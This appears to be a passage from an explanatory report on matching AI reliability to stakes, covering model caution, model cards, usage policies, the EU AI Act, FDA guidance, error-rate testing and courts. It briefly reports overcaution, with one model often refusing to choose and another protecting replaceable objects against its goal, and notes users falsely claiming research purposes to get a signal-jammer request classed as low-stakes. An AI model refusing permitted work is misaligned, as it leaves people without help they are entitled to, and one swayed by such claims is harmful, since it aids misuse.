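The amounts in these gambles were explicit. When Mikaelson and colleagues put similar choices into realistic situations, such as planting a new crop, most models still compared only the averages. The exception was Claude Opus 5, which was strongly cautious in six scenarios. In a scenario about managing a teachers' pension fund, its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt retirees who had no way to recover. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in that scenario. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

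Claude Opus 5 was also the most sensitive to irrelevant changes. Its choices shifted by about 15% of the gamble's average value depending on whether it saw the possible guaranteed sums together or one at a time, while the choices of the other three leading models tested barely changed. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the opposite. Paying attention to context may make a model's choices both more sensible and harder to predict.

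### What developers ask for

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mainly on explained principles, with firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. In other cases, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

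OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, deals more directly with people who rely on a wrong answer. Its guidance is that models should be more cautious and express uncertainty more clearly when a mistake could have serious consequences, and should judge from context when it could. If a request is unclear, the model should usually go ahead, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious. Neither document specifies how likely an answer must be to be right for given stakes, so the model has to set its own threshold.

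### How far to trust the model's judgement

The best argument for letting models judge stakes is that people often can't. OpenAI said that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). No one could review that many answers before users saw them, and a fixed list of emergencies would miss unusual ones. If a user mentions chest pain while asking about a drug, only the model can respond to it in time.

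But the text of a request doesn't always show the stakes. Suppose that of every 1,000 requests with the drug question, 999 come from students, for whom a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, and one comes from the unattended dispensing machine, where the loss is 999. The average loss is about 2, so the best single threshold is about 0.67, and the model should give an answer that is 95% likely to be right. The machine will then act on that answer, although its own threshold should be 0.999. Applying 0.999 to everyone would protect the machine's patients but deny the answer to the 999 students. Better judgement by the model can't solve this, because the requests are identical. The deployer has to tell the model about the machine or apply a stricter threshold outside the model.

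Users can also misrepresent the stakes, whether or not they mean to. McKenzie and colleagues found that mentioning research purposes led their probe to classify a request about a signal jammer as low-stakes. If models withheld more answers when the stakes were high, some users would learn to make false claims, such as that they were revising for an exam. Honest users can mislead a model too. In borderline cases, the share of ChatGPT Health's recommendations that changed rose from 3% to 13% with reassurance from friends or family, although only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

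A deployer could protect against false reassurance by letting the model raise a preset threshold but never lower it. A user could then not lower the threshold by claiming to be a student. The drawback is needless caution, which Claude Sonnet 4 showed when it protected replaceable objects to the detriment of its goal.

Asking the user is often better than guessing. For the drug question, the model could ask whether a pharmacist will check the answer before anyone takes the tablets. A student or pharmacist can reply in a few seconds. If nobody replies, the system can assume that nobody is checking and withhold the answer.

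Models differ widely in how often they ask users questions. When Cahyono and Subramanian gave five models 100 questions about major life decisions, o4-mini asked six or more questions in 51% of its responses, while GPT-4o asked none in 42%. The grading scheme rewarded asking questions, so o4-mini's high safety scores don't show that users would have made better decisions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests in which a scripted patient answers the model's questions, which they describe as the most important experiment missing from research on AI triage.

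In an emergency, even a short exchange can waste time. A conditional answer, such as advice to go to the emergency department if a ketone reading is high, covers several possibilities, but it works only if the patient can take the reading and follows the advice.

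## How developers document intended use

A query containing only two drug names doesn't show whether it came from a student or a dispensing cabinet, so someone has to work out beforehand which uses a model suits. A developer can help by publishing an intended-use statement. To be useful to a deployer, the statement has to cover the task, the users, the people affected, the test conditions, the error rates for different groups of cases, and the uses the developer rules out.

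### What a useful entry contains

Many of these statements follow the *model card*, a short document that Mitchell and colleagues' *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed so that people could compare models before choosing one. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes nine recommended sections. The section on intended use covers the main users and tasks, as well as out-of-scope tasks that are easy to confuse with supported ones. Another breaks down the test results by group, so that readers can see poor results that an average could hide.

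*Building Trust* (2024) points out that a model card that lists the users and the task still doesn't explain how people should use the model. In the pharmacy example, such a card would leave out the database lookup. The paper also proposes a separate scope statement for known faults that the developer can't or won't fix.

Here is a sample entry for the drug case, with invented numbers:

| Field | Entry |
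|---|---|
| Task | Say whether two named drugs are safe to take together |
| Users | Pharmacy students, and pharmacists who look up every answer before dispensing |
| Patients | Adults |
| Tested conditions | 3,000 "safe" answers about drugs approved before 2026, one pair per question, in English, checked against a reference database in October 2026 |
| Errors, common tablets | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
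| Errors, hospital injections | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
| Supported decision classes | Revision, for both groups of drugs (threshold 0.5). Dispensing after a lookup, for common tablets only (threshold 0.9) |
| Excluded uses | Dispensing without review (threshold 0.999), children, pregnancy, newer drugs, questions about three or more drugs |

The entry doesn't support a hospital pharmacist relying on the model for injections, although the overall error rate of 5% would suggest that it does. The error rate for injections is 9%, which is below the 10% that a threshold of 0.9 allows, but with only 1,000 answers the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10.6%. The numbers also justify excluding the unattended machine, since even a 3% error rate is 30 times the maximum acceptable for that use.

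Error rates like these also depend on how the developer measured them. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes "fairness cards", which record the family of prompts, the variation between runs, how often the model refused, and who or what graded the answers. The proposal concerns fairness tests, but the drug entry needs the same details. A model that declines every difficult pair of drugs will make few errors, and a pharmacist who words the question differently from the developer may get more errors than the developer reported.

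The entry covers one narrow task, and the developer of a general-purpose model would need thousands of them. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that even those wouldn't be enough, because risk depends on the whole product and not only on the model inside it. A *system card* therefore documents the model together with the data and software around it. If the pharmacy's software looked up every pair automatically, its system card could report the errors that remained after the lookup, which a card for the model alone could not. The company that builds the pharmacy software is probably best placed to write the sample entry, but it needs the model developer's help.

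### What developers publish

Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), found that fewer than half the models on Hugging Face had model cards in early 2024 (32,111 of 74,970). Developers often left sections of the cards empty. Using topic analysis, the researchers found performance results in only 27% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in.

Disclaimers appeared in 89% of the completed limitations sections in the top 100 cards, compared with 12% across all cards. A typical one was that a medical model was not a clinical diagnostic tool. This rules out diagnosis but gives a pharmacist no information about using the model to check drug interactions.

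More recent audits still find gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, but out-of-scope uses in only about 60%. The paper lists that 60% among items that fell below half, so either the figure or the description must be wrong. The high figure for metrics doesn't prove that practice has improved since 2024, because the two studies chose their cards differently and counted different things.

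*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ten cards against published ethical requirements. The cards generally discussed bias, but most lacked risk assessments and audits. Five of the ten came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so ordinary cards may well be worse. Even a complete card can mislead. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 that found a significant gap between the performance developers reported and how the same models performed in independent use.

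*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the broadest comparison of the largest developers, scoring companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The team set stricter standards for several indicators and added companies it had never scored before, including DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The models it covered, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer the companies' latest.

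The index found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but give limited detail about methods, make the results hard to reproduce, and say little about whether the training data included the test questions. Suppose a frontier model's system card reports a score of 95% on medical exam questions. A pharmacist can't tell from that score how often the model is right about drug interactions, whether its errors cluster in one group of patients, or whether the exam was in its training data. She and colleagues found that a high score on a licensing exam may not carry over to specialist questions. The score is more useful for choosing between two models than for deciding whether either is good enough.

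Evidence from actual use would help more. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed how 13 organisations document what happens after release and found uneven progress. It also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead developers to share information privately. For example, a regulator might learn about a pattern of dispensing errors that pharmacists never hear about.

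### Usage policies as a substitute

A developer that can't write an entry for every task can instead attach conditions to whole areas of use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do this in their usage policies, though with quite different rules:

| | OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | Google, last modified 17 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, or offering others tailored advice that requires a licence | A recommendation about an individual in any of 11 areas, or a dangerous physical action | An automated decision that materially harms someone's rights in a high-risk domain |
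| Human involvement | Human review of actions, and a licensed professional's involvement in advice | For recommendations, review by a qualified person who can change the result | Human supervision |
| Telling people that AI played a part | No specific rule for high-stakes uses | Required for advice and decisions | No specific rule for high-stakes uses |
| Minimum reliability | None | None | None |

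All three policies cover medicine, law, finance, employment, housing and insurance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed definitions. A company may use Claude to explain how investing works without review, but a qualified person has to check a recommendation that a particular client buy a certain fund. The same applies to advice on someone's own taxes and to legal documents that someone will sign or file.

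For the drug question, the student's revision counts as general education and needs no review. The pharmacist is a qualified reviewer, but would have to disclose the use of AI to any patient who receives advice based on the answer. Anthropic also exempts internal research that isn't the final recommendation, so a pharmacist who uses the answer only as a reason to open the database may not have to mention it. The dispensing machine breaks the rule because it acts on answers that nobody has reviewed.

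Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes added controls for autonomous physical actions. If a machine gives a drug directly to a patient, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and the equipment must enforce any dose limit independently of the model. Such a limit would prevent a tenfold overdose, but not a dangerous combination of two drugs at normal doses.

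Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim or approving care that a clinician has ordered. This fits the stakes, since wrongly paying a claim costs the insurer money, while wrongly refusing one can leave a patient without treatment. Dispensing, where the dangerous mistake is a wrong approval, is not on the list of exceptions.

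The scope of the rules has also changed. In an earlier *Usage policy update*, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make one of the listed recommendations. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have narrowed its rule on advice. Its earlier terms, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. The current rule applies to people who build or offer AI tools for others, so a patient who asks ChatGPT about their own medication doesn't break it.

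Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much looser about review than Anthropic's, which requires review before anyone acts. Google's term "human supervision" could mean that someone checks a sample of decisions afterwards, as in the last stage of Nolla's acne trial. Google is stricter with developers who build on its Gemini models. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned any use in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, and the May 2025 version kept this ban. The ban is easy to understand, but on a plain reading it would exclude both the pharmacist, who checks every answer, and the machine, even though the two decisions have very different stakes.

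### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives an intended-use statement legal consequences. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines *intended purpose* as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions. The evidence for that purpose includes the instructions for use, technical documentation, sales material and public statements, so a provider can't advertise a system for hiring and rule out hiring in the manual.

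Under the Act, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which the law firm Cuatrecasas gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The high-risk category also covers products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment, and the dispensing machine would more likely qualify this way. Cuatrecasas also notes that human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. Human review can make a use acceptable under the companies' policies, but the Act requires it as one of several duties for high-risk uses.

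Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and what could change it, foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, but sets no number. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. A provider that met these duties in full would produce something close to the sample entry, but would not have to name decision classes or thresholds.

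Deployers can't count on these instructions yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, listed these dates while the amendment was still a proposal. The EU Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

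### When a deployer becomes the provider

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) includes three changes that can shift a provider's duties to someone else: putting a new name on the system, changing its intended purpose, and modifying it substantially. Under Article 25, an employer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose counts as its provider. The employer would then have to test the system's accuracy and write the instructions itself.

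Whether the employer has changed the purpose depends on what the original developer said it was. If the developer advertised the assistant for recruitment, ranking applicants was part of the intended purpose and the duties stay with the developer, but they pass to the employer if the developer clearly excluded recruitment. A clear exclusion also frees the developer from Article 25's duty to give documentation to the employer as the new provider, although developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to inform companies that build on them. The employer could therefore become responsible for a system it knows much less about than the developer does.

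The European Commission tried to limit this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads them, a system marketed for a broad range of purposes would count as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider had clearly and consistently excluded those uses in all its documents, so a sentence in the terms of service might not be enough.

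According to CEE Legal Matters, regulators might also argue that a developer that mentions a high-risk use in its usage policy has acknowledged it as one of the system's functions. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows companies to screen job applicants if a qualified person reviews the results. Under this argument, that condition could make Anthropic responsible for a high-risk use, while a flat ban might not. Developers would then have a legal reason to ban such uses outright instead of setting useful conditions on them.

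### Whether exclusions only shift blame

Critics see many exclusions as a way for developers to profit from a use while someone else bears the risk. Bloomberg Government describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as protection against legal claims. An exclusion takes little effort to write, and the developer may not be able to enforce it. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend customers, but it couldn't tell the dispensing cabinet's requests from the student's. OpenAI's own products make its position harder to defend. It forbids customers to offer tailored medical advice that requires a licence without involving a licensed professional, yet its own ChatGPT Health has too many users for professionals to review every answer. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT Health doesn't give advice that requires a licence, but telling someone how soon to go to hospital is hard to distinguish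 from such advice.

The argument for exclusions is that the deployer can often prevent a mistake that the developer can't. Only the pharmacy knows that it has connected the model to a cabinet, and a clear exclusion gives its staff a reason to stop. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, argues that users also have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer. Her argument is more persuasive for a pharmacy, which can read the policy before buying the software, than for a patient at home, who may never notice a warning.

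Exclusions in intended-use statements differ in how much information they give deployers. An exclusion such as "Not for hospital injections, because 9% of the answers were wrong" lets a pharmacist judge the risk and perhaps add a second check. "Not a substitute for professional advice" makes the pharmacist responsible without providing the information needed to meet that responsibility. Developers have little incentive to publish a 9% error rate, though, because it could put off customers or be cited in a lawsuit.

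## How regulators scale the evidence to the consequences

A regulator that makes developers measure error rates must also decide how much evidence is enough. Thirty correct answers in a row suggest that a drug checker is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is enough for a revision app. But a dispensing machine with a 5% error rate would have about a one-in-five chance of passing the same test. Requiring 3,000 correct answers from both products would protect patients who rely on the machine, but it might cost more than the app could earn. Regulators therefore sort uses by their consequences and require more evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

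### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes one way to scale the evidence to the consequences in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs or draft paperwork. The dispensing machine would probably fall under the rules for medical devices instead.

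The aim is to establish a model's *credibility*, which means trust, backed by evidence, in its performance for a particular *context of use*. That is the specific role of the model's output in answering a specific question. The company works through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
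3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, in proportion to that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk in step 3 combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be, and FDA recommends considering how likely that outcome is as well. The guidance has two invented examples:

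| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose, without 24 hours of monitoring in hospital? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the AI does | Predicts each participant's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Examines images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
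| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

If the model wrongly classes a participant as low-risk, that person could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment. A wrong volume in Drug B's vials could lead to a wrong dose, for instance if a nurse has to combine vials. The consequence is high in both cases, but Drug B's manufacturer relies on the staff's measurements as well as the model.

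Companies have to rate the consequence without considering how they use the model, so adding a check can lower the model's influence but not the consequence. For the drug question, the consequence is the same with the pharmacist as with the dispensing machine, because a patient could take a dangerous combination either way. The model's influence is low for the pharmacist, who looks up every answer, and high for the machine.

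The two ratings are a rough version of L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The average loss per wrong output is the harm of a wrong decision multiplied by the chance that a wrong output leads to one. The grid leaves out G, the gain from a right answer. Drug A's model spares low-risk participants a night in hospital, but that benefit doesn't affect its risk rating.

FDA's rating of the model's influence for Drug B also seems too low. If a machine underfills a whole batch, staff will notice as soon as they measure a few vials. But if it underfills one vial in a thousand and they measure 20, they have only a 2% chance of finding one. The model is almost the only check for isolated faults, so its influence is closer to high.

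The rating determines how much the company must do in step 4. For some low-risk models, FDA may ask for only minimal information. For high-risk ones, it may ask for everything on a long list that covers the model's design, its training data and its results on separate test data, with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. In the pharmacy, that would mean counting the dangerous combinations that reach patients after the lookup, as well as the model's own errors. FDA wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models but doesn't specify error rates.

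If a model falls short in step 7, the company can test it more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls or change the modelling approach. It can also bring in other evidence, which lowers the model's influence and therefore the standard the model has to meet. For Drug A, a doctor could examine each participant before discharge, but this would reduce the model's influence only if the doctor made an independent judgement rather than simply approving the model's prediction. If none of these measures is enough, the company has to revise or abandon the context of use.

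None of this is binding. FDA's page labels the document "Draft Level 1 Guidance" and "Not for implementation", and Henderson also described it as still in draft in a 2026 article for Drug Discovery News. Even a final version would only make recommendations. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists drafts its drug centre planned to publish that year, includes one on AI in drug manufacturing but no revision of this document. The list doesn't cover final versions, so we can't tell from it whether one is coming. The timing is also harder to predict because the agency has lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer (Bilodeau, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, 2026).

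### From engineering models to medical software

FDA took the ideas in the first three steps from ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The standard covers physics-based simulations of medical devices, such as a calculation of the stress on a hip implant. A simulation used only to choose which implant size to test in the laboratory has limited influence, but one that replaces the test has high influence, so engineers need stronger evidence that it is right.

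The concepts transfer to AI more easily than the evidence does. Engineers know the equations a stress simulation should solve, so they can check that the software solves them correctly and then compare the results with experiments. A model that learned to predict drug reactions from patient records has no such equations. Almost all the evidence for it must come from testing, so the number and choice of test cases matter much more.

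For medical software, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a similar grid in 2014, in *Software as a Medical Device*. It crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role of the software's information, and category IV has the greatest impact on patients:

| Patient's condition | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
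|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information "drives" management when, for example, it helps a doctor decide which test to order next. It "informs" management when it is one option or fact among others. The acne system in Utah, once it prescribes alone, would probably be in category II, because it treats a non-serious condition. A program that chose blood thinners for stroke patients without review would be in category IV.

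FDA is now considering its own grid for medical devices that use generative AI. The grid appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, which has even less force than a draft guidance. One axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, and the other is what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the four levels of the second axis: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. Lenz compares this axis to the probability of harm, because people catch fewer errors as the software becomes more autonomous.

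Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA's concern that a chatbot conversation may begin with general information and become more directive. A patient might start by asking what a drug does and end by asking whether to skip tonight's dose. FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

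The discussion paper omits the information developers most need, which is how much evidence each region of the grid would require and how the regions relate to FDA's three existing classes of device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out both omissions.

FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. Monitoring can collect far more cases than any trial, but patients bear the risk in the meantime. If a dispensing machine with an error rate of 0.5% went into use while its maker collected 3,000 checked answers, about 15 of them would be wrong. *Shadow deployment*, another option in the discussion paper, avoids that risk by running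 the software on live cases without letting it affect care.

### Attaching numbers to consequences

Industrial safety engineers go further and set numerical targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels*. They limit how often a system may fail dangerously, either each time someone needs it or per hour if it works continuously:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
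|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The level depends on the harm the system has to prevent. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and an automatic shutdown is the only protection. If a failure would cause a fatal explosion, the plant's owners might tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is level 3. If a failure would cause only minor injuries, they might tolerate one such accident in 500 years, so the shutdown may fail at most once in 50 demands, which is level 1.

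The per-hour column shows that a small error percentage can still be lenient. A dispensing machine that answers 100 questions a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes a mistake every ten days, or about 0.004 an hour. If every mistake counted as a dangerous failure, that would be about 400 times the limit for level 1. The 0.1% comes from weighing each error against the benefit of the other 999 answers, whereas the standard limits how often failures occur, regardless of how many useful answers come between them.

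These levels don't apply directly to AI. The numerical limits work best for hardware that wears out at random, because engineers can estimate its failure rate from the known rates of its parts. Software instead fails whenever an input triggers a mistake in its design, so the standard mainly prescribes stricter development methods for it at higher levels. Those methods, such as reviewing code against a detailed specification, are hard to apply to a language model, because no specification covers everything it might have to answer.

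### What it costs to prove a low error rate

Without parts to add up or a specification to check, developers have to test. The number of test cases they need follows from the same bound as for a cut-off with no errors. After n independent answers without an error, the 95% upper bound p on the error rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −3, approximately. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

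p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. In the next table, a pharmacist takes two minutes to check each answer.

| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed, with no errors | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate requires ten times as many cases. At an error rate of 0.001%, one pharmacist would have to work on them full-time for more than five years.

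These are the minimum numbers, and a system that only just meets its target will probably fail. A dispensing machine with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the rate its target allows, has only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 answers without an error. To have an 80% chance of passing, its maker would need to test about 19,000 answers and allow up to 12 errors.

Drug A's sponsor would face the same problem. If it tolerated one life-threatening reaction per 1,000 participants sent home, it would need about 3,000 participants whom the model classed as low-risk and who had no such reaction. Many drug trials enrol fewer people than that. But the sponsor could collect the evidence safely by recording the model's predictions while everyone stayed in hospital.

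The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose a developer tests 100 pairs of drugs with 30 wordings of each question, for 3,000 answers. If the model gets either every wording of a pair right or every wording wrong, the test contains only 100 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation between answers about the same pair is 0.5, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, or 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.5), and the bound is about 1.5%. Developers can easily make the mistake of counting rewordings as independent cases, because a language model can generate thousands of them in minutes.

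A test can't prove an error rate much lower than that of its reference answers. Suppose a drug database is wrong about one pair in 500. A test of 3,000 pairs then includes about six wrong entries. If the model is right about all 3,000, it appears to make six errors, and the upper bound on its error rate is 0.4%, so a perfect model fails. An expert could discover this by checking the six disagreements. But if the model learned from the same database and repeats its mistakes, the test shows no errors and there are no disagreements to check. The developer would conclude that the error rate is below 0.1% when it is actually 0.2%. In its draft, FDA asks companies to summarise the performance of the method behind their reference answers, which would help a reviewer notice when a target is too strict for those answers to support.

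### The limits of testing

Some reliability targets are too strict to confirm by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered aircraft control software that should fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

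They also showed that if all someone knows about a system is that it has worked for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will work for the same time again is only about one half. The same is true of separate answers. If every error rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that n correct answers will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For a dispensing machine that has just passed 3,000 tests, this is almost exactly 50%.

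Good engineering also counts as evidence of reliability, but Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds and found none sufficient to establish the reliability required. A careful development process makes faults less likely, but nobody knows by how much. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Several independently written programs can be checked against each other, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Two language models with similar training data could easily have the same weakness.

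They concluded that engineers should avoid designs that depend on such extreme reliability in software. For the dispensing machine, a simple program could block every pair on a fixed list of dangerous combinations, whatever the model's answer. The model would then need to be highly reliable only for pairs that aren't on the list. This resembles lowering a model's influence in FDA's grid, and it requires far less testing than proving that the model almost never fails.

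### Driverless taxis

Testing can work when a system gets enough use and its failures are easy to count. Waymo's driverless taxis in US cities meet both conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that they drove 270 million miles and had 180 injury crashes, and that human drivers would have had 1,000 over the same distance.

With that much driving, chance would be a minor concern for injury crashes. Allowing for random variation, the underlying number would be between roughly 155 and 205, a reduction of about 79% to 85%. The choice of comparison matters more, because human drivers on the same streets at the same times are hard to measure and don't report every minor injury.

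The same distance is barely enough to assess deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than that rate. The same cars therefore provide much weaker evidence about deaths, the most serious outcome, than about injuries.

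Millions of miles on city streets would also be poor evidence about freeway construction sites. And if the company updated its software along the way, earlier versions would have driven some of those miles.

Few AI products could collect evidence like this. A crash is usually obvious, and someone normally reports it if a person is hurt. A wrong answer about two drugs may harm an already ill patient weeks later, and people may not connect the harm to the answer. The maker of a dispensing machine could therefore learn little about its error rate even after it had answered 270 million questions, unless someone checked a sample.

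### Whether risk grids help

Where nobody can measure a rate this well, regulators usually fall back on grids with a few broad ratings. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that such grids give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also argued that typical grids can reliably compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

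FDA's grid could lead to the second mistake. Suppose "high consequence" covers losses from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and "low influence" means that at most one in ten wrong outputs leads to a wrong decision. One company's model informs decisions where a mistake causes a loss of 1,000,000, but other checks catch all but one in 20 of its errors. Its average loss is 50,000 per wrong output, and the grid rates it as medium risk. Another company's model has no other checks, but a mistake causes a loss of only 1,000. The grid rates it as high risk, although its average loss per wrong output is 50 times smaller.

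Cox showed that risk matrices work worst when more severe outcomes tend to be less likely, and that they can then be less useful than choosing at random. This pattern is probably common in AI, because sensible companies add the most checks where a mistake would be worst, which makes those mistakes less likely.

Defenders reply that a grid's main value is to discipline judgement. Nobody knows the exact loss from a wrong decision about Drug A, and a made-up figure could look more precise than it is. Rating the influence and the consequence separately forces a company to explain who relies on the model and what else they know. FDA also encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the test plan with it before testing, which makes it harder to pick a lenient standard after a disappointing result. A reviewer can also dispute a particular rating, such as the low influence rating for Drug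 B.

This is a good reason to write the judgements down early, but a weaker reason to reduce them to "low", "medium" and "high". A company could add a rough range to each rating, such as the share of wrong outputs it expects other checks to catch. Cox recommended carefully explaining the judgements in a grid rather than banning grids. For Drug A, the most useful addition would be the number of untreated reactions per 1,000 participants that the sponsor would accept, because a reviewer could then work out whether the test was large enough.

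## How courts decide whether machine output is reliable enough

US courts judge evidence in two stages. First, a judge decides whether it is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it. Then the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, weighs everything admitted and decides whether it meets the standard of proof. Most of the rules about reliability apply at the first stage, while the consequences of a mistake matter mainly at the second.

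Suppose a patient has a serious bleed after taking two drugs together and sues the pharmacy. The patient's lawyer offers as evidence a language model's analysis, which concludes that the combination caused the bleed. The paralegal who typed the question can testify to doing so, but knows nothing about pharmacology or how the model works.

### Three tests for expert evidence

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure and held that a scientific method must be generally accepted in its field. Some states, including New York and Washington, still use this test. The printout would probably fail it. Many pharmacologists use language models, but that doesn't mean they accept a model's answer as proof of what caused an injury. General acceptance is only a rough guide to reliability, since a field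 can accept a method that nobody has properly tested or be slow to accept a good new one.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court gave federal judges a broader set of questions to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. The Court set no maximum error rate, and no single factor is decisive.

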